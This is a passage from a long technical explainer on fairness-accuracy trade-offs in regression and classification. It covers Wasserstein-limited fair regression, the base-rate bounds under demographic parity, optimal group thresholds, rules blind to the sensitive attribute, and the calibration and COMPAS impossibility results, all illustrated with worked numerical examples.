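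The link between U and the gap at a given threshold is weak in general. Even if the densities involved stay bounded, Chzhen and Schreuder's upper bound on the largest gap is a multiple of the fourth root of U, so dividing U by 16 only halves the bound.

U has the advantage of being in the same units as the excess risk, and U(f*) alone determines the whole trade-off curve. Training with a penalty, which minimizes r(f) + λU(f), also gives a point on this curve, with α = 1/(1 + λ)². Setting λ = 1 gives α = 0.25, which leaves 25% of the unfairness, and λ = 10 still leaves 0.8%. As with the penalties in the previous section, no finite λ removes all of it.

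### Limits in dollars instead of percentages

A relative limit permits a large absolute difference if f* is very unfair. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) instead requires the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' predictions to be at most a chosen ε. For two groups and squared error, the solution keeps the weighted average of the two groups' predictions at each rank and changes only the gap between them. The type of Wasserstein distance determines how the gap changes.

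- W₁ limits the average gap. The solution subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets gaps smaller than that amount to zero.
- W₂ limits the root mean square gap. The solution multiplies every gap by the same factor, which gives one of the mixtures f_α.
- W∞ limits the largest gap. The solution cuts every larger gap down to ε and leaves the others alone.

With a limit of $2 in the wage example, the excess risks are 1.00, 1.13 and 1.25. W∞ has the highest excess risk but guarantees that predictions for a man and a woman of equal rank differ by at most $2.

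*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) relaxes parity in another way, by fixing the share of each group with predictions below a few chosen values and leaving the rest of the distributions free. This suits a user who knows in advance which thresholds will matter, but the groups may differ widely at other thresholds.

### What more data can and cannot reduce

The results so far assume that f* and the groups' distributions are known. Chzhen and Schreuder also prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on how well any method can do on the least favourable distribution in a given class. Let δₙ be an error level that every method trained on n records, even without a fairness constraint, reaches or exceeds with probability at least t on some distribution in the class. Consider a method whose output f̂ keeps at most a fraction α of the unfairness with probability at least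 1 − t′, whatever the distribution. Then for some distribution in the class,

√r(f̂) ≥ max( √δₙ , (1 − √α) √U(f*) )

with probability at least min(t, 1 − t′) (or arbitrarily close to it). The first term is the cost of learning from limited data and usually shrinks as n grows. The second is the price of fairness, which doesn't depend on n.

The bound gives the right rate in at least one case, a linear model where the features are normally distributed and independent of A, and the groups differ only by a constant. With d features, K groups and noise variance σ², δₙ is proportional to σ²(d + K)/n. Chzhen and Schreuder construct a method whose error matches the bound up to a constant factor. They set its target unfairness slightly below α because estimates of the unfairness are uncertain. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so the theorem shows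 how the error shrinks with more data but not how many records are enough.

*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) studies how fast a method can approach f₀ when the model need not be linear. The error is at least that of ordinary regression within one group. A method that adjusts an optimal ordinary regression can match this rate if the maps from the groups' distributions to the barycenter are easy enough to estimate. Under Fukuchi's assumptions, which include smooth maps and no prior knowledge of how the groups differ, the fairness constraint then does not slow the rate of learning. Practitioners can work on the ordinary regression and correct its output afterwards.

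### Where a linear model's unfairness comes from

A linear model that uses A has the form f = βᵀX + γA + β₀. If the features are normal within each group, with mean vector μ_A and covariance matrix Σ_A, Tierny and colleagues split its unfairness into four terms:

U(f) = γ² Var(A) + Var(βᵀμ_A) + 2γ Cov(A, βᵀμ_A) + Var(√(βᵀΣ_Aβ)).

The first term, direct mean bias, comes from the coefficient on A. The second, indirect mean bias, comes from features whose averages differ between groups. The third is the interaction of these two, and the fourth, structural bias, comes from differences in the spread of predictions.

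One feature is enough to reproduce the wage example. Let X follow N(10, 2²) for women and N(13, 3²) for men, and let f = X + A. The four terms are 0.25, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.25, which add up to 4.25. Setting the coefficient on A to zero removes the first and third terms and leaves 2.5.

The interaction can also be negative. If men's feature mean is 15 and f = X − A, the predictions have the same distributions as before, but the terms are 0.25, 6.25, −2.5 and 0.25. Setting the coefficient on A to zero then raises the unfairness from 4.25 to 6.5, because that coefficient was offsetting part of the difference in X. "Direct" and "indirect" describe a model's coefficients, not the causes of a wage gap. Adding or dropping a correlated feature can move unfairness from one term to another.

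Under the same assumptions, f₀ is linear within each group. It subtracts the group's mean prediction, divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplies by the average standard deviation, and adds the average mean. In the example, this multiplies women's coefficients by 1.25 and men's by 0.83.

Tierny and colleagues tested this on three datasets: Communities and Crime; law students' grades, with race as A; and a blood-pressure measurement for more than 130,000 intensive-care patients, with ethnicity as A. The table gives the root mean squared error and the largest gap at any threshold (in percentage points), averaged over 50 runs.

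| Method | Crime, error | Crime, gap | Law, error | Law, gap | Intensive care, error | Intensive care, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with A | 0.15 | 61 | 0.37 | 43 | 10.3 | 15 |
| Linear model without A | 0.15 | 55 | 0.37 | 13 | 10.3 | 14 |
| Correction of direct bias only | 0.15 | 54 | 0.37 | 8 | 10.3 | 14 |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma's 2023 method | 0.19 | 20 | 0.39 | 15 | 12.5 | 13 |
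| Tierny and colleagues | 0.19 | 12 | 0.37 | 7 | 10.4 | 3 |

On the law data, most of the gap came from the coefficient on A. Correcting that coefficient was nearly enough to close it, and the last point of improvement is within the variation between runs. On the other two datasets, correcting direct bias had almost no effect, so the gap must come from the other features. Removing it raised the squared error only slightly for the intensive-care patients, but by about 0.014 on the crime data, which is again close to the between-group variance of 0.012.

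### Errors within each group

The barycenter theorem concerns the average error over the population. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, which earlier supplied a bound based on group means, also has a stronger one based on whole distributions. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its root mean squared errors e₀ and e₁ in the two groups obey

e₀ + e₁ ≥ W₂(Y₀, Y₁),

where Y₀ and Y₁ stand for the distributions of the outcome in each group. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* proves this with the triangle inequality: the distance from one group's outcomes to the shared prediction distribution, plus the distance from there to the other group's outcomes, is at least the distance between the two groups. Group sizes do not appear, so the bound also protects against overlooking a small group. A similar bound holds for other powers of the error, including the mean absolute error.

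If wages in the example had no noise, the right-hand side would be √17, about $4.12. The predictor f₀ has an error of $2.06 in each group, so it meets the bound exactly.

With noise the bound can become empty. The version for noisy outcomes and approximate parity limits the sum of the groups' excess errors from below by

W₂(ν₀, ν₁) − 2(e₀* + e₁*) − ε,

where e₀* and e₁* are the lowest possible errors without a fairness constraint and ε is the permitted W₂ distance between the groups' predictions. If unpredictable variation in wages has a standard deviation of $3 in each group, this is 4.12 − 12 − ε, which is negative and excludes nothing. The barycenter theorem still gives a price of 4.25 in that case, because squared error separates cleanly into noise and distance from f*.

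### Parity among people of equal ability

Demographic parity compares people by their rank in the whole group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter requirement based on a causal model. In this model, each person has an underlying ability V that is independent of A. Both V and A influence the features X, and X influences the outcome Y. Counterfactual fairness requires that the distribution of a person's prediction stay the same when their group is changed, their ability is kept fixed and new features are drawn accordingly.

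If V can be computed from X and A, this is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same V. The best predictor applies the quantile formula separately at each level of ability, and the √α rule still holds. Because V is independent of A, parity at every level implies parity overall, so the best predictor under the stricter requirement can never be more accurate than the best predictor under overall parity.

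The team's synthetic test shows how much error each constraint adds. V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the main feature is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other, with noise uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is almost equal to this feature. Overall parity requires bringing the group means of +0.5 and −0.5 together, which adds a mean squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. Parity at each V requires bringing means of +V and −V together, which adds the average of V², or 0.33. Predicting from V alone, an older approach to counterfactual fairness, adds 0.42 because it also discards the noise that helps to predict the target. In the experiment, the errors of the three methods were 85, 101 and 111 times that of the unconstrained model, close to the 87, 100 and 112 that these figures imply.

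Estimation is harder too, because the method has to divide V into intervals and compare groups within each one. Both the remaining unfairness and the added risk shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving them takes about eight times as much data. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the best predictor at a faster rate.

On law school records, the new method raised the root mean squared error by 5.4% and cut the unfairness at fixed ability to 0.9% of its original value. The ordinary barycenter method raised the error by 5.2% and cut that unfairness to 8.8%. Both methods used estimates of ability from a structural causal model. With estimates from a neural network instead, the new method kept 77% of the overall unfairness, and a predictor based only on estimated ability kept 69%. Both results mean the network's estimates depend on race. The fairness guarantee therefore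 depends on the quality of the estimate of V, which no one can check directly against a person's true ability.

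## Yes-or-no decisions under equal selection rates

The predictor f₀ gives each person a number, but a bank has to approve or refuse a loan. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure of error is the share of people a rule misclassifies, and demographic parity requires only equal selection rates across groups.

### The base-rate gap as a floor

Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The three-step proof uses qₐ for the selection rate in group a and eₐ for the error rate.

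1. Each false positive raises the number of people selected by one, and each false negative lowers it by one. The selection rate qₐ therefore differs from the base rate πₐ by the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives, both counted among the whole group. This difference cannot exceed their sum, which is the error rate, so |qₐ − πₐ| ≤ eₐ.
2. Going from π₁ to π₀ by way of q₁ and q₀ cannot be shorter than going directly, so |π₁ − π₀| ≤ |π₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − π₀|.
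3. The middle term is the demographic parity gap, and by step 1 the outer terms are at most e₁ and e₀. Therefore

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |π₁ − π₀| − Δ_DP.

When both groups are selected at exactly the same rate, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. The proof does not depend on the features or the algorithm, so the bound also holds for rules that use the sensitive attribute.

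In the first example, 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women earn over $50,000. Someone who knew every income could satisfy parity by selecting 30 people from each group. This would reject 10 men who earn over $50,000 and select 10 women who don't, so each group would have an error rate of 10% and the two rates would sum to 20%. Selecting 40 from each group would give error rates of 0% for men and 20% for women, which have the same sum.

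When the groups differ in size, overall error is lowest if all the mistakes fall in the smaller group. That error equals the smaller group's share of the population times the base-rate gap. On Adult this is only 6.4%, but every mistake would affect a woman, and nearly a fifth of women would receive a wrong decision. Zhao and Gordon sum the groups' error rates for this reason.

A second version of the bound, for a representation R, replaces Δ_DP with the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of R, which is the largest parity gap that any rule based on R could have. The paper also gives versions with the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances, but these are much weaker at exact parity. For the Adult dataset, the Hellinger version gives a lower bound of 0.015 instead of 0.197.

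### The floor for cross-entropy

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident wrong probabilities most heavily. For this loss, Zhao and colleagues prove that if R is independent of A, the expected loss of any predictor based on R is at least

|π₁ − π₀| · H(A),

where H(A) is the entropy of group membership.

The pairing of men and women from the section on explained variance shows where this floor comes from. Because R hides sex, each value of R covers men and women in the same proportions as the whole population. A value of R can determine the outcome only if everyone with that value has the same outcome. Since the base rates differ, this is impossible for a share |π₁ − π₀| of the population. In the best case, all the men with such a value are high earners and none of the women are, so predicting income means guessing sex, which has an uncertainty of H(A). In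 the example with 100 men and 100 women, 20% of the pairs are mismatched and H(A) is 1 bit, so the loss is 0.2 bits, which equals the floor.

Balanced groups raise the floor because they make that guess as hard as possible. If nine in ten people are men, the predictor can assign a probability of 90% to every mismatched value and will usually be nearly right. H(A) falls to 0.47 bits, which lowers the floor. But the predictor's loss on the women is large, so a low floor can hide the same harm to a minority as a low overall error rate.

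On Adult the floor is 0.18 bits, or 22% of the entropy of Y. This is a much stronger limit than the bound from the section on erasure, I(Y; A), which was about 5%.

Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that when the features do not determine Y, every algorithm incurs this amount on top of the unavoidable error. A small example contradicts this. Suppose sex is the only feature. The best unconstrained predictor gives men a probability of 40% and women 20%, with a loss of 0.846 bits. The best predictor independent of sex gives everyone 30%, with a loss of 0.881 bits. The increase is 0.035 bits, far less than 0.2. The floor applies to the total loss, much of which may be unavoidable even without a fairness constraint.

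### Adversarial training on Adult

The same distinction applies to Zhao and Gordon's experiment. In their version of Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, so at exact parity the floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates is 0.197. They trained a network with three hidden layers and an adversary that predicts sex from the last hidden layer. The table compares a network without an adversary to networks with four different weights on the adversary's loss. Its last column subtracts the remaining parity gap from 0.197.

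| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Summed error, e₁ + e₀ | Difference in error | Parity gap | Floor on summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The unconstrained network's summed error, 0.275, already exceeds the lower bound of 0.197, so the bound alone does not require any loss of accuracy, even at exact parity. Zhao and Gordon correctly call the results consistent with their theory, but almost any result would be consistent with a bound this low.

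The actual increase in error was small up to a weight of 5, which cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the summed error from 0.275 to 0.295. At that gap, the lottery from the section on feature directions, which keeps the network's decision for a random share of people and predicts "no" for the rest, would have an overall error of 23.1%, compared with 16.6% for the adversarial network. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 to the summed error but reduced the gap by only 0.004. This extra error seems to come more from a failure of training than from parity itself, because at a weight of 50 the network misclassified 12.4% of women, while always predicting "no" would misclassify 11.3%.

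The difference between men's and women's error rates barely changed. Another theorem in the paper bounds this difference by the sum of three terms: the noise in the two groups' outcomes, the total variation distance between the groups' features, and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. If noise accounts for at least half of the unconstrained summed error, the first term alone is at least 0.14, so every difference in the table is within this bound too.

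### The optimal thresholds

The exact loss of accuracy from parity depends on how confidently each person's outcome can be predicted from the features. For a yes-or-no target, the best prediction f*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a] is the probability that Y = 1. Without a constraint, the most accurate rule selects everyone for whom this probability is above ½.

Suppose this rule selects a larger share of group 1. To narrow the gap, we have to reject some people in group 1 whom it selects, or select some people in group 0 whom it rejects. Rejecting someone whose probability is s raises the expected number of errors by s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, so rejecting people just above ½ adds the fewest errors. In a population of N people, of whom a share p belong to group 1, each rejection lowers group 1's selection rate by 1/(pN). The expected error rate therefore rises by p(2s − 1) per unit reduction in the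 gap. Selecting someone in group 0 instead raises it by (1 − p)(1 − 2s) per unit.

The best strategy changes the cheapest decisions first and stops at the same cost, λ, in both groups. Solving for s gives the thresholds:

- in group 1, select if f*(x, 1) ≥ ½ + λ/(2p);
- in group 0, select if f*(x, 0) ≥ ½ − λ/(2(1 − p)).

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the formula in this form and use it to estimate the trade-off curve from samples. λ depends on the permitted gap δ. It is zero if the unconstrained rule already meets the limit, and it never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. λ is also the slope of the trade-off curve, so at a given λ, narrowing the gap by one more percentage point raises the error by about λ percentage points.

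Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived thresholds of this kind for approximate parity, with a trade-off parameter that the user has to tune. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, related the thresholds directly to δ. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the statistical test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. In the proof, accuracy replaces the detection rate and the parity gap replaces the false-alarm rate. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, extended the method to any gap that is a weighted average of the decisions, including the gap in true positive rates. That paper's summary formula for demographic parity omits the 2 in the denominators,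 but its general theorem includes it.

When many people have exactly the threshold probability, the rule must choose among them at random. This happens in the working-hours example, where everyone with long hours has a probability of 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. This gives the rule from the first section, which selects all the women and a third of the men with long hours. Each point of reduction in the gap raises the error by 0.1 points.

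At exact parity, the rule agrees with the predictor f₀ from the previous section. Both thresholds then lie at the same rank within their groups, and f₀ at that rank is their weighted average,

p(½ + λ/(2p)) + (1 − p)(½ − λ/(2(1 − p))) = ½.

The most accurate rule under exact parity therefore selects the people for whom f₀ is at least ½.

Using a threshold other than ½ is equivalent to treating one kind of error as worse than the other. For example, a threshold of 0.6 is optimal when a false positive is 1.5 times as bad as a false negative. Zeng and colleagues (2024) use this equivalence to build the constraint into training, with different error weights for each group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does the same for several sensitive attributes, with weights that can vary from person to person.

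### An example with uniform probabilities

Suppose two groups are of equal size, with probabilities f* spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0. The base rates are the averages, 60% and 40%. The unconstrained rule, a threshold of 0.5, selects 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, so the selection rates differ by 25 points while the base rates differ by 20. The rule's error rate is 28.75% in both groups.

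Because the groups are equally large, the thresholds move by the same amount in opposite directions, and the trade-off curve is

e*(δ) = 0.2875 + 0.2(0.25 − δ)².

| Parity gap (points) | Thresholds | Selection rates | Error | Share of the full price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 28.75% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 60% and 40% | 28.80% | 4% |
| 12.5 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 56.25% and 43.75% | 29.06% | 25% |
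| 5 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 29.55% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 30.00% | 100% |

Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 equalize the selection rates and raise the error by 1.25 percentage points. Halving the gap between the selection rates raises the error by a quarter as much, because the first decisions to change are about people whose two possible outcomes are almost equally likely, while later changes affect more predictable cases. When the selection rates are equal, the two groups' error rates add up to 60%, three times the lower bound of 20%.

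Menon and Williamson prove that the trade-off curve is convex, as do Zeng and colleagues (2024), so each further reduction of the gap in selection rates lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. The curve is convex because choosing at random between two rules can reach any point on the straight line between them.

Unequal group sizes affect how the errors are divided between the groups. If group 0 made up a tenth of the population, exact parity would require thresholds of 0.32 for group 0 and 0.52 for group 1, giving both a selection rate of 60%. The smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far because changing a few decisions there shifts its selection rate a lot. The overall error would rise by only 0.45 percentage points, but the increase would be 4.05 points in group 0 and 0.05 points in group 1. The additional errors in group 0 are all false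 positives. Whether these harm the group depends on the decision. An interview that doesn't lead to a job does little harm, but a loan that someone can't repay may do lasting damage.

### Equal base-rate gaps with different prices

The increase in error has a simple general form. Each changed decision adds |2f* − 1|, so

increase in error = E[ |2f* − 1| · 1(decision changed) ].

Menon and Williamson derive a version of this formula and interpret it as a measure of how closely the probabilities of the target and the sensitive attribute are aligned. In three examples with groups of equal size and a base-rate gap of 20 points, the accuracy lost by requiring exact parity differs greatly.

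| What the rule knows | Error without constraint | Error at parity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and actual income | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Sex and working hours | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
| Group and uniform probabilities | 28.75% | 30% | 1.25 points |

Better features lower the total error but can increase the error added by requiring equal selection rates. If the features reveal everyone's income exactly, every decision changed to equalize the rates is certainly a mistake. With less informative features, some people are borderline, and changing their decisions adds little expected error.

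Requiring equal selection rates can also leave accuracy unchanged when base rates differ. Suppose half of each group has a probability of 0.9, and the other half has 0.4 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0. The base rates are 65% and 50%, but the unconstrained rule already selects half of each group. The requirement can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. If everyone in group 1 has a probability of 0.55, while half of group 0 has 0.9 and half has 0.2, both base rates are 55%, but the unconstrained rule selects all of group 1 and half of group 0.

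The correlation between Y and A is a guide to the accuracy loss only if the features stay equally informative. The first two rows of the table have the same overall shares of Y = 1 and A = 1 and the same correlation, but their accuracy losses differ by a factor of 2.5. This qualifies the conclusion of *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) that the correlation determines the achievable trade-off, and that a higher correlation makes it worse. The paper shows that if the overall shares stay fixed, the correlation is proportional to the base-rate gap. Its simulation with two synthetic datasets supports the direction of the effect.

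### Rules that may not use the sensitive attribute

US employment law forbids employers to base decisions on characteristics such as sex. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine methods designed with such laws in mind, which use A during training but not to make predictions. A rule with access to A does not have to use it, so the best rule without access is never more accurate than the best rule with access. Lipton and colleagues prove that, at the same selection rates, these two rules are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

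A blind rule has to guess the group from the features. With f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the optimal rule selects a person if

f*(x) ≥ ½ + λ(P(A = 1 | X = x) − p) / (2p(1 − p)).

Menon and Williamson derived this rule, with λ on a different scale. It sets a higher probability threshold for people whose features suggest group 1 and a lower one for people whose features suggest group 0. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) finds the same pattern for equal opportunity, where the size of the adjustment depends on how confidently the group can be predicted from the features. If the features reveal A completely, the rule reduces to the group thresholds. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a rule should be at least as legally suspect as one that uses A directly.

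When the decision rule in the working-hours example can't use sex, randomly rejecting some people with long hours narrows the gap with the least added error. This also rejects some women, which partly cancels the effect, so narrowing the gap by one point adds 0.2 points of error, twice as much as when the rule can use sex.

### Who is selected and who is rejected

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the consequences with simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had no influence on past hiring but tended to be greater for women. A blind method by Zafar and colleagues nearly equalized the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and hired long-haired men whom the old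 practice would have rejected for having too little experience.

A similar effect occurs in the uniform example, even with the best possible blind rule. Suppose group 1 is men and group 0 is women, and the rule can use each person's probability M and whether their hair is short or long, but not their sex. Most men have short hair and most women have long hair. Hair length does not help predict the outcome once M is known.

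| What the rule uses besides M | Thresholds for M | Error at parity | Share of women who lose a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.60 for men, 0.40 for women | 30.0% | 0% |
| Hair length that matches sex for 90% of people | 0.625 if short, 0.375 if long | 30.7% | 1.6% |
| Hair length that matches sex for 80% of people | 0.667 if short, 0.333 if long | 32.2% | 4.2% |

With the 80% proxy, the rule rejects a short-haired woman whose probability is 0.65 and selects a long-haired man whose probability is 0.35. When the rule can use sex, the threshold for women can only fall, so no woman's decision changes from yes to no.

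The table also shows a perverse incentive that Lipton and colleagues describe. A feature that helps predict sex but not the outcome improves a blind rule, so practitioners have a reason to collect such features.

If hair length matches sex for only 70% of people, the error at parity is 34.7%, and the best blind rule rejects some people with higher M than others it selects. Only men have M above 0.8, so a very high M reveals sex. The rule selects short-haired men with M = 0.7 but rejects everyone with M between 0.8 and 0.845. It also selects women with M = 0.18 and rejects women with M = 0.3. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) proves that the optimal blind rule is generally not envy-free within groups. Envy-freeness is a weaker property than keeping people in order of merit. The optimal rule with access to A always keeps that order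 within each group.

Lipton and colleagues also studied about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men's and women's actual admission rates were within 1% of each other, so they simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. On test data, the blind method changed 43 applicants' decisions to rejections. Five of these applicants were women, and all five had features more typical of male applicants.

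Without a constraint, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method raised this ratio to 77.6% but could not raise it higher. Group thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

On five public datasets, the researchers measured how high a ratio between the groups' selection rates could be reached by setting a separate threshold for each group while matching the blind method's accuracy. A ratio of 100% means exact parity. The Income data is part of the Adult dataset, and Marketing is the Bank dataset. The groups are men and women for Income and Credit, and married and unmarried people for the other three.

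| Dataset | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, blind method | Ratio, unconstrained | Ratio, blind method | Ratio, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 85% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 89% | 89% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 82% | 74% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 87% | 86% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 80% | 79% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

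Group thresholds did much better than the blind method on four of the five datasets and about as well on the fifth. Part of the blind method's disadvantage may come from only approximating the parity constraint during training, rather than from lacking access to A. On the credit data, it had both lower accuracy and a lower ratio than the unconstrained model. Since the unconstrained model is also blind, an optimal blind rule would not do worse than it on both.

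## Equal error rates and calibration when base rates differ

A perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ, because its selection rates equal the base rates. It satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. It is also calibrated, since everyone with a score of 1 has the outcome and nobody with a score of 0 does. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) counts the exclusion of the perfect predictor as a serious flaw of demographic parity and proposes equalized odds and equal opportunity instead. Any loss of accuracy from enforcing these criteria comes from imperfect prediction.

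Requiring only calibration does not reduce accuracy. The best prediction f* is the probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, so it is calibrated in every group. Conflicts arise only when predictions must also satisfy another criterion.

### Combining demographic parity with another criterion

A group's selection rate combines the rates for people with and without the outcome:

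qₐ = πₐ TPRₐ + (1 − πₐ) FPRₐ.

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting the two equations gives

q₁ − q₀ = (π₁ − π₀)(TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires the left-hand side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, the rule selects people with the outcome at the same rate as people without it, so its predictions contain no information about the outcome. Demographic parity and equalized odds are therefore compatible only if base rates are equal or the predictor is uninformative.

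The equation also implies that, under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates between two groups cannot exceed the gap in their base rates. For example, with base rates of 50% and 30%, a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, the selection rates differ by 8 points. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) also prove this bound in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*.

Calibration conflicts with parity even more directly. A calibrated score averages to the base rate within each group, so two groups with different base rates must have different average scores. Mitchell and colleagues list both results among the field's impossibility theorems.

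### Calibration and equal average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked when a score can meet three conditions at once:

- the score is calibrated in each group;
- people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups;
- people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold at once only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

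The proof needs one equation per group. Let v be the average score of people with the outcome and u the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

πₐ v + (1 − πₐ) u = πₐ.

For a base rate of 50% this becomes u = 1 − v, and for 30% it becomes u = (3/7)(1 − v). The only solution to both is v = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions, including giving everyone the same score.

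The calibrated scores based on working hours illustrate the conflict. Among high earners, the average score is 0.55 for men and 0.40 for women. Among everyone else, it is 0.30 for men and 0.15 for women.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The equations show how nearly. If a score is exactly calibrated and v is the same in both groups, the averages for people without the outcome differ by

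|u₁ − u₀| = (1 − v) · |π₁/(1 − π₁) − π₀/(1 − π₀)|.

With base rates of 50% and 30% and v = 0.6, the difference is 0.23. It falls to 0.03 if v rises to 0.95, and to 0.02 if v stays at 0.6 but the base rates are 32% and 30%. The theorem therefore rules out exact agreement, but the violations can be small in many practical cases. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which Bell and colleagues found many models that approximately satisfied several of the conflicting criteria.

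### The dispute over COMPAS

The theorem appeared during a public argument about COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this reliability as the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome.

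Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct and that one led to the other. Write FNR = 1 − TPR for the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the rule misses. In a group with base rate π, true positives make up a share π(1 − FNR) of the group and false positives a share (1 − π)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

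(1 − π) FPR = π (1 − FNR) · (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing by 1 − π gives

FPR = π/(1 − π) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
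| Correctly selected | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly selected | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

Equalizing the false positive rates makes the groups differ in PPV or FNR instead. If the second group's FPR rises to 30% and its FNR stays at 30%, the rule wrongly selects 210 people in that group and its PPV there drops to 0.5. If the first group's FPR instead falls to 12.9% and its PPV stays at 0.7, its FNR has to rise to 70%.

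The identity has one exception that does not require perfect prediction. A rule that never wrongly selects anyone has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of zero whatever the base rates, and it may miss 30% of the people with the outcome in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions exclude this rule because calibration also applies to the people it rejects, and a larger share of them have the outcome in the group with the higher base rate.

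Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The factor π/(1 − π) is 1.63 times as large at 51% as at 39%. If PPV and the false negative rate were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would therefore be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raises the ratio towards the factor of nearly two that ProPublica reported.

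The gap in false positive rates matters when a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants one fixed sentence and other defendants a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two fixed sentences. With the rates in the table and sentences one year apart, those in the group with the higher base rate would serve about two months longer on average.

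### The thresholds for equal opportunity

The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity also has one threshold per group. These thresholds differ from those for demographic parity because rejecting a person lowers the true positive rate only if that person has the outcome.

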